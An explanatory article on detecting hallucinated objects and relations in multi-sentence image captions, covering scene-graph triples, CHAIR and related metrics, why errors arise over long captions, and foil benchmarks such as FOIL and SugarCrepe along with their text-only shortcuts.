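# Detecting Hallucinated Objects and Relations in Multi-Sentence Image Captions: Benchmark Design and the Limits of Scene-Graph Checks

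## What a hallucinated caption is and what a scene graph records

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It is often used for captioning, where the user supplies a photograph and the model writes a description, usually several sentences long in current systems. A hallucination is anything in that description that the image does not support. Researchers use "captioner" for the model that writes the caption and "detector" for the model or metric that judges whether the caption is true of the image. Some detectors first convert the caption into a scene graph, which records objects, their attributes and the relations between them.

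Detection matters because developers train new VLMs partly on captions that other models wrote, and those captions often contain hallucinations (Saito, Shinoda et al., *HalDec-Bench*, 2026). It also matters to readers who cannot check a caption against the picture. Some visually impaired people, for example, prefer a correct caption to a complete one (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, 2018).

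### Kinds of error

Imagine a photograph of a harbour. A man in a yellow coat stands on a jetty. A black dog is in a boat, and beside the boat is a red bucket. Behind the jetty, a bicycle leans against a shed. A captioner produces this:

> A man in a yellow coat stands on a jetty. He holds an umbrella. There is a black dog beside a boat. Behind the jetty, a bicycle leans against a shed.

There is no umbrella, so the second sentence contains an object error. The third contains a relation error: the dog and the boat are both real, but the dog is in the boat. Writing "a blue coat" would have been an attribute error, and writing "two black dogs" would have been a number error. The caption also omits the red bucket, but this is not a hallucination, because captions are summaries and are not expected to list everything in view.

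Papers classify these errors differently. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts an object's number, type and location at the object level, and relations and events at a "scene level". Saito and colleagues label number, location, direction and relation separately, and add a label for misread text. The dog beside the boat could plausibly go under location or relation in their scheme, so relation-error rates from different papers cannot be compared without checking the labels. In Saito and colleagues' data, attribute errors such as wrong colours and textures are the largest category for many captioners.

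A sentence like "He is waiting for a ferry" is harder to classify, because the photograph neither shows this nor rules it out. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates "intrinsic" object hallucinations, where the object is wrong or definitely absent, from "extrinsic" ones, where the image cannot settle whether the object exists. Both count as hallucinations under the definition used here, since the image supports neither. Saito and colleagues had their annotators mark sentences "unknown" if the image could not settle them, such as those about a smell, the wind, or an object too small to make out, and dropped these sentences from the evaluation. That makes the labels cleaner, but a detector's score on their benchmark doesn't measure how it handles sentences like the one about the ferry.

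### The caption as a list of triples

The unit of a scene graph is the triple. Lin, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *DiscoSG*, use two sorts: a relation between two objects, such as (man, wear, hat), and an attribute of one object, such as (hat, has_attribute, red), shortened here to (hat, is, red). Sentence by sentence, the harbour caption yields eight:

- (man, wear, coat), (coat, is, yellow), (man, stand on, jetty)
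- (man, hold, umbrella)
- (dog, is, black), (dog, beside, boat)
- (bicycle, lean against, shed), (bicycle, behind, jetty)

Already the second line depends on somebody, or some program, having worked out that "He" is the man in the first sentence. Real captions are a good deal bigger. The 400 that Lin and colleagues annotated by hand average 181 words and about 20 triples, with ten distinct objects each. (The same paper introduced D-FOIL, a set of 200 pairs of hallucinated and corrected captions.)

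The format is useful because it shows exactly where a caption is wrong. Six of the eight triples are true of the photograph, and anyone can point to the two that are false. However, a count has no slot of its own and has to be recorded as an attribute, and a hedge such as "possibly" has no obvious place at all. One invention can also produce several errors. If the captioner had written "He holds a striped umbrella over the dog", the nonexistent umbrella would produce three false triples. A tally of false triples therefore weights each invention by how much the captioner wrote about it.

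Triples also allow exact definitions of the errors, though the exactness can surprise. Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*, write *V* for the set of objects in the image, *E* for the set of relations among them and *G* for the set of true triples. For a triple (*v*₁, *e*, *v*₂) taken from a model's answer, they then distinguish:

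- an object hallucination, if *v*₁ or *v*₂ is not in *V*;
- a relation hallucination, if both objects are in *V* but *e* is not in *E*;
- a prediction error, if the objects are in *V* and the relation is in *E*, but the triple is not in *G*.

The umbrella is an object hallucination. The triple (dog, beside, boat) is a prediction error, because the bucket is beside the boat and so "beside" belongs to *E*. Without the bucket, the same sentence would be a relation hallucination. That difference seems unlikely to matter to a reader. Wu and colleagues' judging procedure also seems not to distinguish the two cases, since they ask a language model whether each triple follows from the image's scene graph, and the dog's triple fails that test with or without the bucket. Below, "relation error" covers both cases.

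### Precision, recall and what the caption is scored against

An automatic scorer needs something to compare a caption with, often a reference caption, which is a description that the evaluator treats as true. Suppose a person has written this one for the harbour: "A man in a yellow coat stands on a jetty. A black dog is in a boat, and beside the boat is a red bucket." It yields seven triples and leaves out the bicycle and the shed.

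Precision is the share of the caption's triples that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's triples that also occur in the caption. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Four triples match. Three are about the man, his coat and the jetty, and the fourth gives the dog's colour. Precision is 4/8, recall is 4/7, and F1 is 0.53.

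Of the four triples that failed to match, the two about the umbrella and the dog's position are false, and the two about the bicycle are true. Precision penalizes all four equally because the comparison can establish only that a triple is missing from the reference caption. Establishing whether it is true of the image requires information about the image. If the evaluator instead has a list of nine triples true of the photograph (the reference's seven plus the two about the bicycle), six of the caption's eight triples match and precision rises to 0.75.

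The table adds a corrected caption, with the umbrella removed and the dog put in the boat, and a very cautious one that contains only the first sentence.

| Caption | Triples | Against the reference: precision / recall / F1 | Against the image list: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 8 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.71 |
| Corrected | 7 | 0.71 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.78 / 0.88 |
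| First sentence only | 3 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.33 / 0.50 |

The corrected caption contains no errors, yet its precision against the reference is only 0.71. A low score is therefore weak evidence of hallucination unless the reference is very thorough. F1 can also rank a hallucinated caption above a true one, because it penalizes omissions as well. In the last column, the hallucinated caption scores 0.71 and the short true one 0.50. This happens with real captions too. Rohrbach and colleagues show a photograph of a woman on a cell phone for which one captioner added a bench that was not there and another did not. SPICE, a score based on the F1 overlap of two scene graphs, gave 0.22 to the caption with the bench and 0.13 to the one without.

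Scoring against the image list has a drawback, because someone has to write that list and can always add another relation, such as the shed being behind the jetty or the man being near the dog. A person can still measure precision against the image, at least in principle, by judging each claim on its own, but the denominator of recall depends on where the annotator stopped. Annotated scene graphs of images have the same gaps as captions. Wu and colleagues took their images from GQA, a dataset that comes with such graphs, and found that some of the graphs left out relations needed to answer questions about the picture. They kept only images with at least five annotated relations, and had a VLM propose further triples for three human annotators to check. If a triple is missing from a graph like that, there is reason to suspect it is false, but its absence doesn't prove it.

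Reference-based metrics compare a caption with reference captions, while reference-free metrics compare it with the image. Some metrics use both. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025), in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, point out that the older reference-based scores, including SPICE, never take the image as input and assume that the references reflect it perfectly. Reference-free metrics instead assume that the model doing the comparison is right about the image. CLIPScore, for example, measures how close the image and the caption lie in the representation space of a pretrained model. Petryk, Chan and colleagues note in *ALOHa* (2024) that it does not show which words are wrong. They also think references are still useful, as a record of what people found worth mentioning.

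### CHAIR and its list of 80 objects

The usual starting point for measuring hallucination in captions is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It comes in two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{number of mentioned objects}}$$

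$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of sentences that mention at least one such object}}{\text{number of sentences}}$$

Lower is better for both. The computation uses string matching. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular, and uses a synonym list to map them onto 80 object categories from COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday photographs. For example, "player" becomes "person", and a special rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. A category is a hallucination if the caption mentions it but the image's ground truth does not include it.

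The ground truth combines COCO's object labels with the objects that people named in the reference captions, because each source is incomplete. People leave things out of captions, as the harbour reference left out the bicycle. COCO annotates "dining table", while people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone wrongly raised the hallucination rates. With both, they found a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of the captions that the models of the time produced on a standard test set.

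In the harbour caption, five words map to the list: man, umbrella, dog, boat and bicycle. One is hallucinated, so CHAIR*ᵢ* is 1/5. CHAIR*ₛ* depends on whether we count sentences or whole captions. One of the four sentences contains a hallucinated object, so counting sentences gives 1/4. In 2018 a caption was a single sentence, so the two counts were the same. Papers that now apply the metric to long descriptions, such as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), divide the number of captions with a hallucinated object by the number of all captions, which gives 1/1 for the harbour caption.

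The choice has large effects on long captions. Saito and colleagues found errors of some kind in 6.5% of the sentences that GPT-5 wrote. If errors were independent across sentences, which is surely not quite true, about 45% of nine-sentence captions from that model would contain at least one. A per-caption rate therefore rises with caption length even when the per-sentence error rate stays the same. It also records only whether a caption contains a hallucination, not how many, as *THRONE* (2024) notes of CHAIR*ₛ*.

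Neither version penalizes omissions, so a captioner can lower its score by writing less. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) notes that an empty caption has a hallucination rate of zero, and therefore reports recall alongside CHAIR. Its new training data cut the share of answers with a hallucinated object from 76% to 9% while recall rose from 0.21 to 0.32, so the drop cannot be explained by answers leaving out more objects.

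CHAIR cannot detect relation errors because it first reduces a caption to object names. "A dog beside a boat" and "a dog in a boat" both become {dog, boat}, so the relation error in the harbour caption doesn't change the score. Colours and counts are also lost in this step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), who still use CHAIR to label their data in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, give the example of a caption that describes one person on the left and one on the right when the image shows only the one on the left. They also describe false alarms. When a caption says that an empty park looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. It also counts the colour orange as the fruit often enough that they removed the word from their main analyses.

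CHAIR also misses hallucinated objects that are not on its object list. If the captioner had put a lantern in the man's hand instead of an umbrella, CHAIR*ᵢ* would have dropped from 1/5 to 0/4, a perfect score for an equally false sentence. Petryk and colleagues tested this with captions in which one object had been swapped for a similar one. CHAIR identified a wrong object in 79% of the hallucinated captions when the swaps were among COCO objects, but in only 14% on a comparable set built from images with a wider range of objects.

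Their own metric, ALOHa, replaces the fixed list with a language model that extracts whatever objects a caption mentions. It then matches these by meaning to objects from the references and an object detector, and uses the score of the worst match for the whole caption. On the wider set it found the wrong object 45% of the time. On the COCO swaps it found only 40%, well behind CHAIR, for which that test is close to ideal. ALOHa could catch the lantern, but it would miss the dog because it also compares only objects, and the dog and the boat are both in the image.

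## How models come to fabricate content over several sentences

A captioner writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the image and all the text so far. When the model that described the harbour came to the dog and the boat, its input already included its own false sentence about an umbrella. Early work attributed the extra errors in long captions to length. More recent experiments suggest that the causes are what the text already says and how much of the image it has already described.

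### One token at a time

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, set out the usual procedure. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, and an alignment module converts them into visual tokens, which are vectors in the same space as the language model's vectors for words. The model joins these to the vectors for the prompt and for the caption so far, and passes the whole sequence through its layers. The last layer's output at the final position gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

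$$p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the image, *q* the prompt and *y*₍<t₎ the caption up to that point. A decoding rule then picks one token, the model appends it to the caption, and the computation starts again. This goes on until the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit.

Ordinary decoding doesn't check finished sentences against the image or revise words already written. Suppose a captioner has written "He holds" about a man whose hands are out of view. The sentence now needs something that people hold, and "an umbrella" may well be the most probable continuation. Once the caption includes an umbrella, mentions of rain and wet planks become more probable too.

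The decoding rule alone can greatly change how often a model hallucinates. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested an early VLM, mPLUG-Owl, in *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. Its hallucination rate was 24.7% when it always chose the most probable token and 42.4% when it sampled from the five most probable. To measure these rates, they trained a language model to compare descriptions with reference captions, but its judgments matched human labels on only 57% of mPLUG-Owl's descriptions. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, though judge error is less likely to explain an 18-point rise than a small one.

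### Typical scenes and uncertain words

An umbrella is a natural mistake to make about a man in a coat, since the two often appear in the same captions. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how strongly two objects *a* and *b* go together as

$$\frac{|S(a) \cap S(b)|}{|S(a)| + |S(b)|}$$

where *S*(*a*) is the set of descriptions that mention *a*. If 100 descriptions mention an umbrella, 300 mention a coat and 40 mention both, the value is 40/400, or 0.1. For each caption they added up this value over every pairing of a hallucinated object with another object in the caption. Captions with hallucinations had higher totals than captions without. That is weaker evidence than it sounds: as the formula is written, a caption with no hallucinated objects has nothing to add up and scores zero, so the totals would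 differ even if the hallucinated objects were random ones.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (an LVLM is a large VLM), Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) offer a better reason to think that the scene matters. They gave each model five different prompts for the same image and checked which hallucinated objects came back. Only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of an object that appeared in just one of the five responses. So the errors are far from random, and something about the particular image makes them recur. That could be a typical scene or a mast that looks like a closed umbrella.

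Captioners also tend to give low probability to the words for hallucinated objects. Zhou and colleagues scored each object's uncertainty as −log *p*, which is about 0.1 for a word with probability 0.9 and about 3 for a word with probability 0.05. Most hallucinated objects had high uncertainty. In three models with 7 billion parameters each, Fazli and colleagues measured how much probability each earlier layer gave to the tokens that were most probable in the last layer. This probability built up in earlier layers for words that named real objects than for words that named hallucinated ones.

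Saito and colleagues found that hallucinated sentences received higher likelihoods than correct ones when they used the largest Llama-4 model to score sentences from their collection of model-written captions. They paired each sentence with a randomly chosen image to limit the image's influence, and the trend was similar with the correct image. They take this to mean that the hallucinated sentences fit the language model's learned patterns better.

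The two results may be compatible. Zhou and colleagues scored single words under the model that wrote them, while Saito and colleagues scored whole sentences, mostly from other models. A captioner might split its probability between an umbrella, a rope and a fishing rod, giving each a low value, even though "He holds an umbrella" is an ordinary sentence. A red bucket beside a boat is harder to guess without the photograph. This explanation is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, the likelihood result implies that a detector that relies on how natural a sentence sounds will tend to favour false sentences.

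### Length as the first explanation

The early papers mainly noticed that hallucinations come late in a description. Zhou and colleagues gave each object a position score, its index in the description divided by the description's length, and found that hallucinated objects were concentrated towards the end. They suggested that a model describes the image accurately at first, and that earlier errors and growing uncertainty then cause it to hallucinate. They proved small theorems about the effects of co-occurrence and uncertainty, but for position they only cited work on error accumulation in time series.

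Wang and colleagues tested length directly by raising the maximum that mPLUG-Owl could write:

| Maximum length in tokens | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 33.1% | 35.7% | 35.9% | 37.0% |

The increase is only four points and depends on the same unreliable judge. The rate is also measured per description, so it rises with length even if each sentence stays as reliable as before. Wang and colleagues read some of the longest responses themselves and saw a concise opening followed by what they call "a divergence of imagination", though some hallucinations came early. They suggested cutting responses short. The wording of the request had a bigger effect than the length limit. Averaged over three models, the rate was 26.3% for "Generate a caption for this image" and 45.2% for "Please restore the scene in the image with words".

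In *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found the same trend for LLaVA-1.5 using CHAIR, the object-matching metric. They argue that the model increasingly neglects the image because the number of image tokens is fixed while the text grows, so the image makes up less and less of the input. An image of 500 tokens, for example, falls from 91% of the input after 50 tokens of text to 50% after 500. This explanation is plausible, but a rise in CHAIR with caption length fits other explanations equally well, because many things change as a caption gets longer.

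### Changing the context and leaving length alone

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate these factors. Using LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, they first reproduced the familiar finding that hallucinated objects become more frequent towards the end of a response. They then changed the models' input in two ways. In one test, they cropped each image to a central square with about a third of its area and annotated the crops afresh. In the other, they kept the whole image but added two sentences describing it to the prompt and asked for other details.

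Both changes moved the curve towards the beginning of the response. In the harbour example, the second test would be like telling the captioner about the man and the dog and asking what else is in the image. It could then describe only the bucket, the bicycle and the shed before it had to stop or invent content.

Adding sentences to a prompt also makes the input longer, which alone could have made the errors appear earlier. In a follow-up, Zheng and colleagues therefore compared prompts with zero, one or two sentences of description, all padded to four sentences. Hallucinations still came earlier with each added sentence of description. The cropping test adds no text, so a shrinking share of image tokens can't explain its result.

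Zheng and colleagues attribute the shift to two demands on a long answer, completeness and coherence. A complete description has to keep supplying content, and when the model runs out of things it can recognize, it extrapolates from the scene. In a coherent one, each sentence should fit the earlier ones without repeating them, which pulls the model's attention (the weights it gives to different parts of the image) both back towards regions it has described and away to new ones. They compared attention maps for pairs of objects within a caption and found that the maps were more similar for pairs of hallucinated objects than for pairs of real ones. The maps they show for hallucinated objects are also diffuse. This fits the idea that the model has found nothing definite to describe, but it's a correlation, and the cropping and prompt tests are stronger evidence.

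They also used these patterns to identify likely hallucinations and make them less probable during decoding. With greedy decoding, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions containing a hallucinated object from 52.2% to 41.6% without making the captions much shorter (average length went from 100.8 to 100.0).

They conclude that context, not length itself, causes the extra hallucinations. The experiments support this reasonably well for the models they tested, although the main comparison used only 50 images and counted only objects. Whether relation errors follow the same pattern is an open question. In ordinary captioning, a model uses up the visible content as it writes more, so someone who asks for a longer description should still expect more errors. Position in the caption alone predicted which objects were hallucinated with an AUROC of about 71% in all three models.

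In data from newer captioners, a sentence's content explains errors better than the length of the text before it. Saito and colleagues found that incorrect sentences were most common in the second to fourth positions, whereas the last sentences should be the worst if errors accumulated. The first sentence, usually a general overview, was the most reliable, and the error rate fell after the sixth. They think it fell because late sentences are often closing remarks with little detail, such as "The overall atmosphere is peaceful," which names no object that could be missing from the image.

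### Removing an early error

Context can cause errors when the model runs out of things to describe, or when the context itself is already wrong. Testing the second cause requires removing an early error and seeing what happens to the rest of the caption, as Peng, Yang and colleagues did in their paper on the SENTINEL system, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025).

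In one experiment, researchers had LLaVA-1.5 write captions by greedy decoding and counted the real and hallucinated objects in each sentence. They then repeated the process but eliminated hallucinated objects from the second sentence only. The later sentences, which they left alone, contained fewer hallucinated objects and more real ones than before. Intervening only at the third sentence had a similar effect.

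Peng and colleagues' supplement explains how the intervention works:

1. The model samples five candidates for the next sentence, stopping each at the first full stop.
2. A scene-graph parser extracts the objects that each candidate mentions.
3. An object detector, Grounding DINO, checks whether those objects are in the image.
4. The procedure keeps a candidate without hallucinated objects, and the model continues from there.

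Applying this to every sentence reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 33.5% on Object HalBench, a test for detailed descriptions. It also slowed generation, mostly because the model had to write several versions of each sentence.

The single-sentence test is the most direct evidence here that one error leads to others, because Peng and colleagues changed the earlier text and found that the later text changed. It probably overstates the effect somewhat. A caption that invents an umbrella in its second sentence may mention it again in its fourth, so removing the first mention can remove the second without preventing any new fabrication. The replacement sentence also differs from the original in ways other than accuracy. It might contain fewer objects or direct the caption towards a part of the image that is easier to describe.

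Peng and colleagues then moved the intervention into training to avoid the slow decoding. They built pairs of candidate sentences, one clean and one hallucinated, that continue the same error-free text, and trained LLaVA-1.5 to prefer the clean one. This cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 4.3%. The rate fell only to 8.6% when they built the data by extending the preceding text with the model's own unfiltered sentences, and to 14.3% when they extended it with hallucinated sentences. They read this as further support for stopping the first error, though it is less direct than the decoding test because it compares training sets rather than captions in progress.

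Errors also carry over between answers in a conversation, an effect researchers call snowballing. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how a model's hallucinations affect its later answers. *MM-Snowball* (2026), a benchmark for longer dialogues, describes the resulting answers as "internally coherent but progressively detached from the visual evidence". The description also fits a bad long caption, so someone who reads one closely without the image may find nothing wrong.

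### From sentence error rates to caption error rates

How often this happens depends heavily on the captioner. Saito and colleagues found the highest sentence error rate, 26.6%, in ShareGPT, an open captioner from 2023, and the lowest, 6.5%, in GPT-5. Their main text gives the same 6.5% for Gemini 3 in one place, but the appendix reports that 93.5% of GPT-5's sentences and 92.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's were correct, which puts Gemini's error rate at 7.6%.

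The earlier estimate of 45% for nine-sentence captions from GPT-5 follows from a general formula. If each sentence is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a caption of *n* sentences contains at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to Saito and colleagues' figures, first at each captioner's average caption length and then at nine sentences for every captioner.

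| Captioner | Sentences with an error | Labelled sentences per caption | Captions with an error, own length | Captions with an error, nine sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 8.8 | 93% | 94% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 6.9 | 77% | 85% |
| Llama-4 | 14.8% | 7.4 | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 6.4 | 42% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 5.0 | 33% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 4.5 | 26% | 45% |

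GPT-5's figure at its own length is low partly because it wrote about half as many sentences per caption as ShareGPT.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. The SENTINEL experiment suggests that one error makes others more likely. Some images are also harder than others, and Saito and colleagues found more errors on illustrations and on images with text. Both effects concentrate errors in fewer captions, so the share of captions with an error should be lower than the formula gives. If GPT-5 got 2% of sentences wrong on nine images in ten and 47% wrong on the tenth, the average would still be 6.5%, but only about 25% of nine-sentence captions would contain an error, not 45%. Without any assumption about how errors cluster, the figure could be anywhere from 6.5%, if every sentence in the affected captions were wrong, to 58.5%, if no caption had more than one error.

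The figure could also be too low, because the nine-sentence column assumes that GPT-5's rate on captions of four or five sentences would hold for captions twice as long. If Zheng and colleagues are right, a model makes more errors per sentence once it has described what it can recognize and has to keep going. The two biases work in opposite directions, and the table can't show which is larger.

The lowest rates also call for some caution for other reasons. Saito and colleagues rechecked 539 sentence labels and found 97% of them correct. A 3% labelling error hardly matters for ShareGPT, but it is almost half of GPT-5's error rate. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is about one percentage point on fewer than 2,500 sentences each, which could easily be due to chance. Both models date from the second half of 2025, so their rates should not be assumed to hold for later captioners.

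## Test pairs made by changing one word in a short caption

Labelling captioners' actual errors is slow because a person has to compare every sentence with the picture. A faster way to test a detector is to change one word in a true caption to make it false, then check whether the detector flags the error. The false version, called a foil caption, forms a minimal pair with the original. The two differ only in the error under test, so the tester knows exactly where it is.

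### Building FOIL from COCO captions

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, made such pairs from COCO's photographs and the captions people had written for them. They worked in four steps:

1. They took the 73 COCO object categories with one-word names and paired words from the same broader class, such as bicycle with motorcycle or bird with dog. This gave 472 pairs of a target word and a replacement.
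2. They used 256 of these pairs for training captions and the other 216 for test captions, so that a model could not simply memorize replacements.
3. They replaced a noun only if more than one of the image's captions mentioned it, and only with a word that was not among the image's object labels.
4. They had a captioning model, Neuraltalk, rate the resulting foils and kept the one it found most probable, which should be the hardest to spot.

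For example, "a black dog in a boat" could become "a black zebra in a boat" or "a black cat in a boat". Neuraltalk would presumably score the cat caption higher. The last step cut about 3.3 million candidates to 297,268 caption pairs on 97,847 images.

FOIL has three tasks. A model is given an image with one caption and must decide whether the caption is correct, then find the wrong word in a foil, then supply the right one. The best model of 2017 scored 64.1% on the first task, where chance is 50%. It accepted 92% of the correct captions but detected only 36% of the foils. The majority vote of three people was right 92.9% of the time. On the second task, the same model found 38.8% of the wrong words when it was told that the error was a noun, where chance was 23.3%. The best score on the third task was 22.2%.

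People also missed some foils. All three annotators accepted a caption about "Blue and banana large birds", in which "banana" had replaced "orange". Shekhar and colleagues attribute this to vagueness and metaphor. A simpler explanation is that their program treated the colour "orange" as the fruit, a mistake CHAIR also makes.

### Solving FOIL with a list of objects

A year later the classification task was close to solved. *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions* (Madhyastha, Wang and Specia, 2018) reduced each image to 80 numbers, the count of objects in each COCO category. It reduced each caption to its words, ignoring their order, and trained a small neural network on both. The network reached 96.5% with COCO's own object annotations and 95.1% with the output of an object detector, both above the human score.

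A classifier with COCO's object labels can detect most of FOIL's altered captions just by looking for a noun without a matching object, because FOIL only uses replacement words that are missing from the image's labels. CHAIR works in much the same way, and Petryk and colleagues found that it classified 92.5% of FOIL captions correctly.

A more serious problem for FOIL is that the same network still scored 89.3% when Madhyastha and colleagues removed the image and left only the caption's words. They found that the foil word influenced the decision most in 96.6% of test captions, so something about the replacement words themselves made them detectable.

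Word frequency probably explains much of this. If "glove" seldom occurs in the captions people write but often serves as a replacement, a classifier can learn that captions containing "glove" are usually foils. Separating the word pairs into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, because the individual words recur. Of the 73 nouns, 70 serve as replacements in the training captions and 71 in the test captions, so at least 68 serve in both.

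Shekhar and colleagues had checked for this kind of shortcut by training a text-only model. It scored 55.6%, and they concluded that language bias was minimal. But Madhyastha and colleagues trained a similar model that scored 85.1%. A low score from one text-only model is therefore weak evidence that a test cannot be solved without the image. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledged FOIL's bias in private correspondence and said they were working on a fix.

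They had also made smaller sets in which the changed word was a verb, adjective, adverb or preposition. Madhyastha and colleagues detected no language bias in these sets. Yet one of their models scored 89.7% on prepositions with only object counts to represent the image. The counts are the same for a dog in a boat and a dog beside one, so much of that score presumably came from the wording.

### Foils that sound wrong

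Other benchmarks had cruder shortcuts. Many of them tested whether a model understands how objects, attributes and relations combine, and made their foils by rule, for example by swapping two words or shuffling the sentence. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected some foils that anyone can reject without seeing the image, such as "The grass is eating the horse", "Olives and grape inside a plate" and "Empty zebras".

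Tests with two programs that never see the image showed how serious the problem was. One, Vera, rates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar. For each pair, each program chose the caption it scored higher. On 9 of 10 existing benchmark tasks, one of these programs beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP, the image-text model behind CLIPScore.

SugarCrepe was their repair. They asked ChatGPT for foils that were fluent and made sense, and checked by hand that each one was false of its image. They then removed whatever bias the two programs could still find. For each pair they computed a gap for each program *M*,

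$$g = M(\text{true caption}) - M(\text{foil})$$

and discarded pairs until the gaps were symmetric around zero. If 300 pairs favoured the true caption by certain amounts and 100 favoured the foil by the same amounts, they kept 100 of each. This left 7,512 pairs, on which both programs scored between 49% and 50%.

SugarCrepe changed conclusions about training CLIP on foils, a common way to improve the model. On older word-replacement foils, this training raised accuracy from 77.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.5%, about the human level. On SugarCrepe's replacements, it raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, from 84.8% to 88.3%. Most of the apparent progress had come from learning what rule-made foils look like.

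### Whether the repair holds

It holds for the two programs that Hsieh and colleagues used as filters, and not for much else. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 benchmarks and tested 12 of them with a language model that saw only the captions. They scored a caption of *n* tokens by its log-likelihood,

$$\log P(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

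and chose the more likely caption of each pair. Every term in the sum is negative or zero, so a longer caption tends to score lower. Dividing by *n* removes most of this effect and leaves a measure of how natural the wording is.

Caption length alone is nearly enough to solve part of SugarCrepe. Some foils add an object or an attribute to a true caption ("and a robot toy"), so the foil is longer. When captions were scored by the sum of their token log-probabilities, not divided by length, the text-only language model LLaMA-2 got 92.0% on added objects and 93.6% on added attributes.

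Their strongest text-only baseline was a small captioning model that they fine-tuned on COCO captions and ran without its image input. The table compares it with the smaller CLIP model they used and with VQAScore, which is the probability that a VLM answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the caption describes. The VQAScore figures come from *BEiTScore* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026).

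| SugarCrepe foil | Captioner without the image | CLIP | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object added | 97.8% | 77.2% | 95.4% |
| Attribute added | 99.3% | 68.2% | 91.6% |
| Object replaced | 71.6% | 90.9% | 97.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 74.0% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Relation replaced | 81.6% | 69.2% | 88.3% |
| Objects swapped | 74.4% | 61.4% | 82.9% |
| Attributes swapped | 78.4% | 64.0% | 93.5% |
| Average | 82.4% | 72.9% | 92.0% |

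The additions inflate the average, but without them the captioner still leads CLIP by 76.0% to 73.1%. CLIP does better only on replaced objects and attributes. VQAScore evidently uses the image, since no text-only model comes near its 97.6% on replaced objects. On relations, though, it leads a text-only model by less than seven points.

Some of the captioner's advantage came from fine-tuning on COCO, since the true captions come from COCO and ChatGPT wrote the foils. Without this fine-tuning, the captioner still averaged 79.0%.

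Udandarao and colleagues also tested filtering with a model. The grammar checker used in SugarCrepe's filter averaged 52.7%, close to chance, as intended. Two models from the same family that the filter had not used scored about 68%, and a different language model scored 79.5%. Such a filter removes only the differences that one model can detect. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, offering several of each, and having models match several captions to several images at once.

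Winoground, an older set of 400 hand-made items, follows the last of these recommendations. Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, and each caption is true of one image. A text-only model always prefers the same caption, so it is right about one image and wrong about the other. VQAScore chose the right caption for both images in 60.8% of items, while people did so in 89.5%.

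SugarCrepe's reputation has been slow to change. *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning* (2025), published a month before the critique, calls it "a debiased dataset". Gomes and colleagues still used the benchmark a year later, in a comparison without a text-only baseline.

### Objects outside COCO and errors nobody planted

FOIL's other weakness is its small vocabulary. Petryk and colleagues built nocaps-FOIL to test their metric ALOHa on a wider range of objects. They started from nocaps, a set of captioned photographs with many objects that COCO lacks. In each caption, they looked for a word that matched one of 600 object classes, or a close relative of one, and replaced it with the tenth most similar class. They didn't use the most similar class because it was often a synonym, which would have left the caption true. A grammar checker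 removed clumsy results, leaving 2,500 pairs. The procedure they describe doesn't check that the new object is absent from the image, so a few of the foils may be true.

CHAIR, with its fixed list of COCO objects, fell from 92.5% accuracy on FOIL to 58.3% here, not far above the 50% for guessing.

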